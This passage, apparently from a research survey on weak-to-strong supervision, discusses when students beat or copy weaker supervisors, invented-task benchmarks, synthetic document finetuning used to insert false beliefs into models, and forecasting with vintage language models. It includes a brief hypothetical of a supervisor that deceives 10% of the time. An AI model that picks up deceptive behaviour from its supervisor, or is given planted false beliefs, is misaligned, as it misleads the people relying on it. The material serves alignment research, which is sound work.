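A student that has learned supervisor B's labels perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 75%. If it samples at temperature 1, it is right 75% of the time, which is no better than its supervisor. Its accuracy rises to 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 99% at 0.25. Zhang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a model that samples at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its sources. They also prove that a model sampling at a low enough temperature beats a single source whose mistakes are random.

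When labels come from several supervisors, even systematic mistakes can cancel out. Suppose three supervisors label items in the majority example, and each reports a different attribute. Each is right 75% of the time, and its errors are completely systematic. A student that trains on a random mixture of their labels and gives the most common answer learns the majority rule exactly. Zhang and colleagues think their models do something similar. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's choice.

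Other measurements support this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average and by more than five in some positions, as we would expect if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders.

The reason the model capped at 1500 didn't improve is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer mistakes to cancel out, and they did find less variety in the games with higher caps. But all three models may have reached the limit of what a network of this size could learn from the training, since the two successful ones also stopped at about 1500. A model trained on games by much stronger players would help distinguish these explanations. It would also provide the ceiling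 needed to calculate PGR.

This is still the clearest experimental evidence here of a gain by a student trained from scratch. The student's training data contained no books or expert games, but it did include a huge number of good moves by weak players, mixed in with their bad ones. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

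In the chess puzzle experiments of Burns and colleagues, by contrast, students had trained on games by stronger players but recovered almost none of the gap when the supervisor was very small. This may be because each student had a single supervisor rather than a crowd whose mistakes could cancel out, but the tasks and training methods also differed.

### Earlier students that beat their teachers

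Students had beaten the models that taught them before anyone used the term weak-to-strong. In *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello and colleagues trained students on the outputs of a model with the same design, and the students did better than that model on image and language tasks.

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on labelled pictures and had it label 300 million more. They then trained a student at least as large as the classifier on both sets, adding noise such as random distortions of the pictures. They repeated the process with the student as the next supervisor. The final model classified 88.4% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, a record at the time.

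Neither experiment withheld the correct labels. The noisy students trained on them directly. The born-again students learned from a model that had already fitted the correct labels for the same training data, and some also trained on those labels. These experiments show that a student can improve on its supervisor's outputs, but not that it can do so from flawed labels alone.

Training on another model's outputs can strengthen the dominant patterns and weaken the minor ones. Wu and Sahai point to this as one explanation for gains by students with the same design as their supervisor. Early stopping has a similar effect on the student models that Medvedev and colleagues study.

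### Does a strong enough student end up copying?

A Bayesian argument suggests that such gains can't last. A stronger student can consider more hypotheses about what produces its labels. If it is strong enough, one of them will be an exact account of how the supervisor answers, including its mistakes. That hypothesis predicts the weak labels better than the truth does, so with enough labels the student will converge on it.

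The majority example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a pretrained student assigns the majority rule 1,000 times the probability of the rule that only the first attribute counts, and then trains on Supervisor A's labels. Under the majority rule, the student has to treat a quarter of the labels as random errors, which lowers that rule's log-likelihood by an average of 0.81 bits per label. The first-attribute rule predicts every label, so its log-likelihood doesn't fall. A preference of 1,000 to 1 equals about 10 bits, so about 12 labels erase it. A preference of a million to one would last for about 25 labels.

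Most of the results for students without latent answers fit this argument. Medvedev and colleagues' students end up with their supervisor's errors unless training is stopped early. The students trained by Oh and colleagues lose most of their gain if training continues until they fit every label. A chess model that imitates its sources perfectly and samples at temperature 1 plays no better than its best source.

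Wu and Sahai's student seems to be an exception, since it can represent its supervisor and fits every weak label, yet does much better than the supervisor. But their analysis assumes more features than labels. If there were many more labels than features, the labels would determine the supervisor's direction, and a student that fitted them all would have to copy the supervisor.

The argument also holds only if the student can represent the supervisor's behaviour exactly, which a larger model can't necessarily do. Suppose 90% of a supervisor's answers are honest and the rest, chosen at random, are deceptive. A student that can only represent "always honest" and "always deceptive" will learn to be always honest, because that fits the labels better. Only a student that can also represent the mixture will learn to deceive 10% of the time. The counting student is protected in the same way, because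 it can't learn Supervisor A's rule however many labels it gets from A.

One proposed remedy is to limit the total influence of the weak labels by giving each new label less weight than the one before. If all the labels together could count for no more than 9 bits, the student with a preference of 1,000 to 1 would keep the majority rule indefinitely. But somebody would have to choose the limit without knowing whether the student's preference was correct. The remedy also would not help an untrained student, which has no such preference.

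Experiments with pretrained students don't settle how soon copying would begin. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, the opposite of what the argument predicts for very strong students. In chess, PGR fell as the student grew, as the argument would predict. A larger student may both know more about the task and be better at imitating its supervisor, and an experiment that varies only the student's size can't separate the two effects.

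## Can the task be invented, so that no text about it exists?

Researchers can invent a task for a pretrained student instead of training a student from scratch. The student keeps its general skills, but its pretraining data can't contain the answers if the questions are about people, physical laws or languages made up after pretraining ended.

Several groups have built material like this, mostly to test memory or reasoning.

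### Fictional people and events

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new fictional society for each test. A program builds family trees, makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability, and gives everyone a name, a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then fills in templates to write a short article about each person. Among 50 people there are 2^1225 possible patterns of friendship, so a student can't have read about the same society before.

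The articles state only immediate family ties, such as sibling or son. To name somebody's nephew, a model has to find the person's siblings and then their sons. Finding a second cousin takes five steps. A separate program works out the correct answers from the facts and a definition of each relationship.

In terms of the earlier chess example, PhantomWiki withholds the answers but not the concept, because the student already knows English and what a nephew is. A strong model with the articles in its prompt can start answering without a supervisor.

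In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent 100 events, write 15 documents about each in styles such as news reports and blog posts, and write five questions per document. They then gave GPT-4o each question without its document and discarded the ones it could still answer, along with duplicates, which left 3,036 of the 7,500 questions.

Isolated made-up facts don't suit a weak-to-strong experiment because they can only test memorising. For example, a model can't work out from anything else that Thomas Bright discovered the made-up Waterfall Whisper phenomenon. If the student has read the document containing this fact, the answer has leaked, and if it hasn't, it has no latent knowledge to elicit. TOFU, an earlier set of fictional questions and answers for testing unlearning, has the same limitation.

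Such questions can be misleading even as a test of memory. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two thirds of the events, then gave it multiple-choice questions about all of them. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on events in the training documents, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on events the model had never read about. Knowledge of the specific events may account for as little as half a point of the 13-point gain.

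The gain came from the fictional documents, because training on ordinary web text alone didn't produce it. The model may have learned what kind of answer suits such documents. Some wrong options were also easy to rule out. For example, "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, including the one about the discoverer. An experiment with invented material therefore needs some test items whose documents the student has never read.

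### Altered laws of nature

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) made 108 new physical laws for *NewtonBench* by changing the operators or exponents in 12 real ones. They adjusted the units of each law's constant so that both sides of the equation still had the same units. A model runs simulated experiments, for example by choosing two masses and a distance and reading off the force, and then submits a formula. The researchers know the correct formula because the simulator uses it.

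Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could recall the laws by asking three models to guess them without any data. All three scored zero, even with a hint that the law differed from the real one. On an older benchmark that only rearranged real equations, GPT-4.1 got 35% right without data, so disguising a known law isn't enough to prevent recall.

Knowledge of real physics still helps with an altered law, since a model can expect gravity to depend on mass and distance, for example. But this knowledge can also mislead the model. In one test, GPT-4.1 measured the force at a series of distances, and each time the distance doubled, the force fell by a factor of 2.83. Under the real inverse-square law, it would have fallen by a factor of 4. The correct exponent was 1.5, but GPT-4.1 still submitted the inverse-square law. When it could run code to fit the exponent, it found the right one.

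Altering a physical law causes a problem for weak-to-strong experiments because the student's prior knowledge is then wrong rather than missing. A student that disagrees with its supervisor about the altered law may be returning to real physics, and the confidence loss would reinforce that. Its score would then be a poor measure of how well weak labels elicit correct latent knowledge.

Other benchmarks offer ways to study or reduce the effect. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a scene with ordinary physics alongside scenes that each change one law. The simulator in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) accepts arbitrary force laws, so a researcher could choose one that doesn't resemble a famous equation. *PhysGym* lets researchers vary how much prior knowledge a model receives about each problem.

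NewtonBench would offer a large gap between supervisor and student. Without code, GPT-4.1 found 5.8% of the laws and GPT-5 found 75.9%, though GPT-5 found only 40.3% in the hardest setting. These scores are for 2025 models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), for example, runs newer ones on the benchmark. But a model that can find the law by experiment doesn't need a supervisor, so to use the benchmark for weak supervision, researchers would have to remove the experiments and put the evidence somewhere else.

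### Constructed languages

A constructed language is one that was deliberately designed, such as Esperanto. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 21 million sentence pairs in English and 21 of these languages, and uses the paired translations as correct answers. Models were better at translating languages that borrowed their vocabulary from natural languages. Training worked for all eight languages that had enough paired text.

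However, these languages already exist, and all but about 430,000 of the sentence pairs are in Esperanto. A student may have read many of these pairs in pretraining. To avoid this, a researcher would need a new language. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to build one in stages, including its sounds, grammar, vocabulary, spelling and a grammar handbook.

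Even if the language were invented, the student would know a lot about how languages usually work. Taguchi and Sproat found that models handled grammatical patterns common among the world's languages much more easily than rare ones. Inventing a language with rare patterns would therefore withhold more knowledge from the student.

If a language model writes the sentences, it may break the rules of the new grammar, which makes correct answers harder to guarantee. Similarly, when Gong and colleagues tried using Llama 3.3 70B to write their articles, it introduced factual errors, so they kept to templates. For a new language, a program that applies the grammar would be a safer source of correct answers.

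The advantage of an invented grammar over a list of made-up facts is that its rules cover new cases. Suppose nouns for things that float take a special ending. A model that infers this rule from examples can use what it learned in pretraining about which things float to give the right ending to a noun that wasn't in the examples.

### A rule the student could work out

A suitable task needs a hidden rule of this kind and material from which the student can infer the answers. The earlier example of the damp steel tank had both, but people have written a great deal about corrosion. If the researcher invents the subject, they control everything the student has read about it. Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed below.

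Suppose a researcher invents some minerals and alloys. When warm, half of the minerals give off a gas called orrin and the other half give off one called pell. Orrin corrodes three quarters of the alloys, and pell corrodes a quarter of them. Merchants ship the minerals in alloy crates. A crate is class B if the gas will corrode it and class A if it won't.

1. A program assigns the gases and the alloys' weaknesses at random, then works out the class of every crate.
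2. A language model writes many documents about each mineral and each alloy, as well as shipping records that list which mineral travelled in which crate. None of them mentions the classes or says what happened to a crate.
3. The researcher trains the strong model on all these documents as plain text. The weak model gets only the documents about minerals.
4. The researcher finetunes the weak model on the correct classes of some crates. This is the supervisor, and it labels a second set of crates, made from different alloys.
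5. The strong model trains on those labels. The researcher then tests it on a third set of crates, again made from different alloys.

The alloys have to change between sets, or the models could learn from the labels which alloys corrode. For a new alloy, the supervisor can use only the gas as a clue. Its best strategy is to answer B for orrin and A for pell, which is right 75% of the time.

The supervisor's mistakes then all fall on the other quarter of the crates, where the alloy resists orrin or corrodes in pell. A student that copies the supervisor gets all of these crates wrong, while one that uses what it read about alloys can get them right. Accuracy on these crates therefore measures fairly directly how well the weak labels elicited the student's knowledge.

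The design also prevents the student from improving by averaging out the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor's labels contain no information about the alloys, so a student that has read nothing about them has an expected score of at most 75%, regardless of its size or when training stops.

To measure the effect of leaked answers, the researcher would train three copies of the strong model on different documents and give them all the same weak labels:

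| Documents the student reads | Best score it can expect | Source of any gain over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals only | 75% | None |
| Minerals and alloys | 100% | Inference |
| Minerals, alloys and reports that state the classes of the test crates | 100% | Inference or recall |

Unrelated text can replace the missing documents so that all three copies get the same amount of training. If the second student beats its supervisor by 12 points and the third by 18, then 6 of those 18 points depended on stated answers. Each student also needs its own ceiling, measured by training a copy of it on correct labels for the crates that the supervisor labelled.

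This matched control is cheaper than most, because the researcher only has to continue training copies of an existing model.

The class names are deliberately meaningless, so a student that has read the documents but seen no labels should score about 50%. This meets the earlier requirement that prompting alone shouldn't solve the task. If the task were to predict whether a crate would corrode, a strong student might answer correctly without any supervision.

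Because the names mean nothing, the student must work out from the labels that the classes depend on corrosion. This is difficult because, as in the majority-rule example, the supervisor's rule fits the labels better than the correct rule does. The researcher should vary the number of labels to see when the student starts to copy the supervisor.

### How well can a model learn from invented documents?

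The proposal works only if the student can reason with what it learns from the documents. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents so that it absorbs their content. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how deeply models believe facts inserted this way.

The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false fact is true, such as one where people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model turned the description into varied documents, including textbooks and news articles. The researchers then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), with stating the fact in the prompt and with directly editing the model's weights. They tested 24 false facts.

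One set of tests checked whether models used the false fact when the task didn't mention it. The researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained with SDF and models that had the fact in their prompt usually gave answers that fitted it, while directly edited models mostly did not.

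In other tests, the researchers challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Most beliefs from SDF survived these tests, while those from prompting often did not. The model's internal representations of the SDF facts were also often similar to those of facts it had learned in pretraining.

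The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned an inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Probes could also distinguish such facts from genuine knowledge. This favors invented minerals over altered laws of nature, because nothing in pretraining contradicts a claim about an invented mineral.

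The closest category in the study was events after the model's knowledge cutoff, since its training data didn't contradict those either. SDF did well there, but the result is hard to interpret. The real events were often surprising, so even without SDF, the model tended to find the false versions more plausible.

Two features of the study also limit what it shows about inference. The world descriptions included possible consequences of the inserted fact, so the documents may have stated some of the conclusions being tested. Slocum and colleagues also usually inserted one fact at a time, whereas a student classifying a crate has to combine a fact about a mineral with another about an alloy, each learned from separate documents.

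### Writing documents without giving the answer away

Suppose a language model writes the training text and is told that a mineral gives off orrin and that an alloy corrodes in orrin. It may add that nobody should store the mineral in the alloy, which would leak the answer. Templates avoid this, but models may learn less from repetitive text. In the FictionalQA experiments, training on structured lists of facts raised question accuracy the least, even though the model had nearly memorized the lists. This may be partly because there were far fewer lists than documents. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that inserted facts generalized better from varied documents than from paraphrases of a single description.

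One solution would be to show the writer only one mineral or one alloy at a time. It could then vary the style freely without being able to work out the class of any crate. It would need only the names to write the shipping records. The researcher could still search the finished documents for statements about damage, in case the writer made some up.

The proportion of invented text matters too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made it 5% of the training mixture because at 50% or more, models seemed only to memorise the documents word for word. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document because, without either, the model tended to bring up the inserted fact when answering unrelated questions.

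### Does inserted knowledge behave like pretrained knowledge?

Tests suggest that inserted knowledge of plausible facts often behaves like ordinary knowledge, but it may be unusually easy to elicit. If a model mentions cake temperatures in unrelated conversations, that fact is very salient to it, while a superhuman model's knowledge of some obscure property of code may be far less salient. Weak-to-strong gains on invented tasks could therefore overstate the gains to expect on real ones, even with no leaked answers. Training the student on other text after the invented documents might make the knowledge less salient, and the researcher could then check whether the gains remain.

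Inserting knowledge can also fail. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that models learn facts new to them more slowly than familiar ones, and the 2026 experiments with medical codes showed the same pattern. A student may therefore need many documents about each alloy before it can use the information. If it learns too little, its low score would look like a failure of weak supervision.

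The ceiling run can detect this. If a student trained on correct labels still scores only about 75% on crates made from new alloys, it either hasn't absorbed the documents or can't combine them. Learning speed is another clue, because a student that has read about the alloys should need fewer correct labels to reach a given accuracy than one that has read only about minerals.

### Weak-to-strong experiments on invented tasks

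No published experiment seems to have taught a strong language model an invented task using a weaker model's labels, so there is no PGR to report for such tasks. The closest result is the failure of unsupervised elicitation on the poems about the sun, where the researchers invented the criterion for a good poem but used no weak supervisor.

Some weak-to-strong experiments have used invented numerical tasks. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used randomly generated functions to test the theory of misfit. In one version, the models' representations came from pretraining on other random functions from the same family. In another, they came from adding errors to the true representation. The experiments then followed the usual weak-to-strong steps on new functions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows a similar procedure with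 a different training objective. In its version with added errors, the error size is 0.1 for the strong model and 9 for the weak one.

Nobody had written about these functions, so there were no human answers to leak. But the students got their head start from correct answers to closely related tasks, or directly from the true representation. They didn't have to infer anything from text, as a language model would with the invented minerals.

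PhantomWiki could also support an easy-to-hard experiment, in which the supervisor labels only easy questions and the researcher tests the student on hard ones. The researcher could measure difficulty by the number of reasoning steps a question needs. Gong and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's scores fell sharply as that number and the collection of articles grew. For example, the supervisor could label questions about nephews, and the researcher could test the student on second cousins. But the student has already learned what both words mean, so a gain would show that it can carry out longer chains of reasoning, not that the weak labels had taught it which concept to use.

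## Can the task be built from facts later than the training data?

Knowledge that researchers insert through invented documents may be unusually easy to elicit. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about real events after the student's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The student learned the relevant background in ordinary pretraining, but its training data didn't contain the answers because the events hadn't happened yet.

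### Which later facts could a student infer?

Nothing written before a lottery draw helps anyone predict the winning numbers. A strong model can only guess using the known odds, and a weak model can do that too. The strong model's ceiling is then no higher than the supervisor's score, so PGR is undefined.

Election results are partly predictable from polls, past results and economic figures, and a strong model may have learned more than a weak one about how these relate to the outcome. The results of many experiments are also partly predictable. For example, whether a new alloy will resist seawater depends on chemistry that earlier papers partly describe. In these cases, the student has latent knowledge that its supervisor may lack, so the student's ceiling can be above the supervisor's performance.

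Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on chance, because theorems follow from axioms that the student has already read. Only the student's ability limits how well it can score. But nearly all published theorems are true, so a model that always answered "true" would score very well. Researchers would have to add false statements, such as refuted conjectures, and make sure the wording didn't reveal which statements were false.

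### A forecasting experiment

A forecasting version of the weak-to-strong experiment could run like this:

1. Researchers choose a weak and a strong model with the same cutoff. They finetune the weak one on questions about events shortly after the cutoff, with the real outcomes as labels. This is the supervisor.
2. The supervisor gives a probability for each question in a second set, and the strong model trains on those probabilities.
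3. Supervisor and student both answer a third set of questions about later events, and the researchers score them once the outcomes are known.
4. For the ceiling, another copy of the strong model trains on the real outcomes of the second set.

The three sets need to cover separate events. If the ceiling model trains on who won one state in an election, it also learns something about the neighbouring states.

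No published experiment seems to have this form. In such an experiment, chance would limit the ceiling. Suppose the likelier outcome has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the rest, given everything written before the cutoff. A model that used this evidence perfectly would be right 75% of the time. A supervisor that recognised the likelier outcome on the easy half and guessed on the rest would be right 70% of the time. With a gap of only five points, PGR would be very sensitive to noise. Adding questions would help less than usual because real events are rarely independent, and a single recession, for example, can settle dozens of economic questions.

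Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) ran into this problem in *Reading or Remembering?*, which tested whether models that might remember past US growth figures produced better forecasts from the Federal Reserve's published statements and minutes. With 50 quarters to score, they could reliably detect only differences in forecast error of at least about 9 to 13%, and the differences they measured were a few percent.

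Scoring the probabilities instead of plain yes-or-no answers helps to separate chance from error. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the evidence supports a probability p and the model forecasts q, then on average

Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from chance, so no model can reduce it. It is the same for the supervisor, student and ceiling, so it cancels out of PGR, but it still adds noise to the measured scores. The second term is the model's own error.

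The formula also implies that real outcomes can be worse training labels than a weak supervisor's forecasts. If p is 0.7 and the supervisor's forecast is 0.5, the forecast has a squared error of 0.04 relative to p, while the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, has an average squared error of 0.21. With few training questions, a student trained on the forecasts could therefore do better than the "ceiling" model trained on outcomes. With more questions, the randomness in the outcomes averages out but the supervisor's bias doesn't, much like the random and systematic label errors that Burns and colleagues compared.

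### Waiting for the outcome or looking back

The safest questions are about events that haven't happened when training ends, because the student can't have read the answers. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that such an evaluation can take months or years. Researchers often backtest instead, which means asking about past events as if from an earlier date.

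In a backtest, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a company closes at the end of 2024. Journalists write little about it in 2025, so a program that generates questions from 2025 news will rarely produce one about the company's sales that year. A model could learn that any company in the questions probably survived. *Pitfalls* recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked.

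Search tools can also leak answers. In one of the paper's examples, a search limited to earlier dates returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work well either. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), this is because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge was available at a given date. A backtest therefore needs a student whose training data ends before the events.

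### Why a stated cutoff isn't enough

A model's effective cutoff can differ from the one its developer states. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated effective cutoffs by measuring how well models predicted successive monthly versions of Wikipedia pages. A model should best predict the version closest to its training text.

One model can also have different effective cutoffs for different subjects. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's public, indexed training corpus for passages from Federal Reserve documents. The latest passages dated from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. An earlier cutoff like this doesn't leak answers, but the student may lack evidence that the researchers think it has. Answers can leak if the effective cutoff is later than the stated one.

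When a model is questioned to test for leaks, a score above chance doesn't prove that it saw the answers. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random strong quarter above a random weak one, which is 50% for pure guessing. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 60% on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. It can't have known the figures, so it must have had general expectations about dates that happened to fit. Six of seven modern models still scored significantly higher than a baseline of models with reliable yearly cutoffs, which suggests that the six remembered the outcomes.

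A negative result is also hard to interpret. *IdeaScientist* (2026) used papers published from January 2026 as targets for a system that proposes research ideas. To check for prior knowledge, it gave each of five models the titles of ten such papers and asked what the papers contained. No model recognised any of them, but *IdeaScientist* says this doesn't prove that the models were unaware of every paper. A model might also have read a paper's finding without being able to connect it to the title.

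### Language models that stop in the past

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. Researchers already know what happened after that date, so they can test the model on decades of later events without waiting.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on a corpus of about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of the corpus, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and court records. To keep modern language out of the later finetuning, the researchers allowed answers to use only words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of function words.

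They tested the model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia timelines. The first test measured the model's surprisal at a description of each event, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. Surprisal began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such rise. Luo and colleagues warn that this does not rule out leakage, because a decade's average can rise even if the training data included some of the events.

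They therefore also asked models to explain events and give the year, using 1,744 questions that a modern model could answer. The better of TypewriterLM's two finetuned versions gave a correct explanation and year for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. When only the explanation had to be right, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6% (about seven of the 1,168 later events).

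Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes with misleading dates. The library's records may date journals and other series by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

Leaks at this rate needn't ruin an experiment. If a student remembered the answers to 0.6% of the test questions, this could add at most 0.6 points to its accuracy, or 0.06 to PGR if the gap is ten points. But the recall test probably misses some leaks. TypewriterLM could recall only a small share of the events before 1913, although its training data must have covered many more. Answering a yes-or-no question is also easier than explaining an event, and finetuning may bring out facts that prompting doesn't.

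In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but an earlier version still contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released model contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

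### What talkie knows and what it can write

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested talkie on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. They scored models in two ways. In the first, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a genuine period answer than to several wrong ones. In the second, the model wrote its own answer, and another language model judged it. The table gives scores out of 100.

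| Model and method | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, probabilities | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Web-trained version of talkie, probabilities | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie, written answers | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Talkie finetuned for conversation, written answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, written answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

When Underwood and colleagues scored seven models on the probabilities each gave to the answer options, talkie had the best overall score. When models wrote their own answers, it was far behind GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model from OpenAI. The two methods aren't directly comparable, since a model can pick the right option by guessing. But talkie may well have knowledge of the period that it can't use in writing, and weak supervision is meant to elicit such knowledge.

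Chronologic's questions are about talkie's own period, so they don't test whether the model can infer anything later. Levine and colleagues took a first step towards testing this by measuring talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 historical events. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This may mean that events closer to the cutoff are easier to foresee, but leaked text and changes in vocabulary could produce a similar curve.

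### Smaller models and a careful audit

A smaller vintage model, GPT-1914, has 774 million parameters and was trained on 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that it matched the period's style much better than GPT-4o did when given examples in its prompt, though its passages were less coherent. They described pretraining on old text as the only approach guaranteed to be free of anachronism. Later findings make this guarantee doubtful, since TypewriterLM and talkie both leaked despite extensive filtering.

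*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how later text can get past a date cutoff. The model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 classical Chinese books selected to predate 1840. Liu's first attempt dated many of the books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of imperial reign names up to 1840, it continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

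For the new corpus, Liu re-dated the books with the help of a language model and deleted passages containing late names and dates. A search for other signs of later writing still found at least four whole books that were probably too recent, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model revealed this material, so a researcher who needs a student without later knowledge has to search the training text as well as test the model.

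Even a clean corpus may have no sharp cutoff. Measured relative to a modern model, events after 1840 were about 38% more surprising to Lüshi-1840 than events up to 1820, but the rise began in the decades before 1840. Court historians didn't compile the chronicles for the reign of 1821 to 1850 until 1856, so the corpus has relatively little about those years. A student with an 1840 cutoff may therefore lack the most recent evidence for a forecast.

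### Can a vintage model reach a later discovery?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving a model only what was known in 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at this kind of test. In that project, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model, on text from before 1900.

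Hla then trained the model further on old physics texts and used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that contradicted the physics it had learned. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the model had to explain why nineteenth-century theory failed. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for an earlier stage of the training, gives a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation and names a later version as the best. That score doesn't show that the model found a new physical principle, let alone general relativity.

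Contamination is a concern here too. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model's training data included some post-1900 text, and Hla trained a separate model without it. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 was instruction-tuned on answers written by modern language models, which could introduce later ideas.

The task itself also reveals part of the answer. The model received a short list of the unexplained results that overturned classical theory, whereas a physicist in 1900 didn't know which of many unexplained results would do so. If the reward also favours explanations that agree with modern physics, reinforcement learning can gradually teach the model the answer.

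Hla's *GPT-1905* has the same number of parameters and a cutoff just before Einstein's papers of 1905. Comparing the two models could show how much five more years of evidence help. However, GPT-1905 also trained on more text, about 40 billion tokens instead of 22 billion.

None of this is weak-to-strong training, because no weaker model supplies the labels. A weak-to-strong version could ask yes-or-no questions about later experiments, such as whether a compound dissolves in alcohol. There are too few famous discoveries to give reliable scores, but ordinary results from later journal articles could supply thousands of questions.

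### Are vintage models strong enough to be students?

Luo and colleagues compared vintage and modern base models on standard multiple-choice tests. ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Random guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends by | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
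| GPT-1900 | 3.29B | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24B | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | 13B | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55B | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Current vintage models are poor stand-ins for a strong student. Talkie is only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, and TypewriterLM is mostly worse. In the original weak-to-strong experiments, a model at roughly GPT-2's level was a weak supervisor.

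Part of the difference comes from modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which was still well ahead. Poor scans also weaken vintage models. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

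Vintage models can sometimes do simple tasks that didn't exist in their time. Levine and colleagues gave a series of vintage models example Python functions and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few problems, far fewer than modern models with the same architecture, and every correct program was a single line or a small change to an example. For instance, talkie turned an encoding program into a decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with scale. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a vintage model at GPT-3's level that summer and estimated that they could collect enough old text to train one at GPT-3.5's level, which would be a far more useful student.

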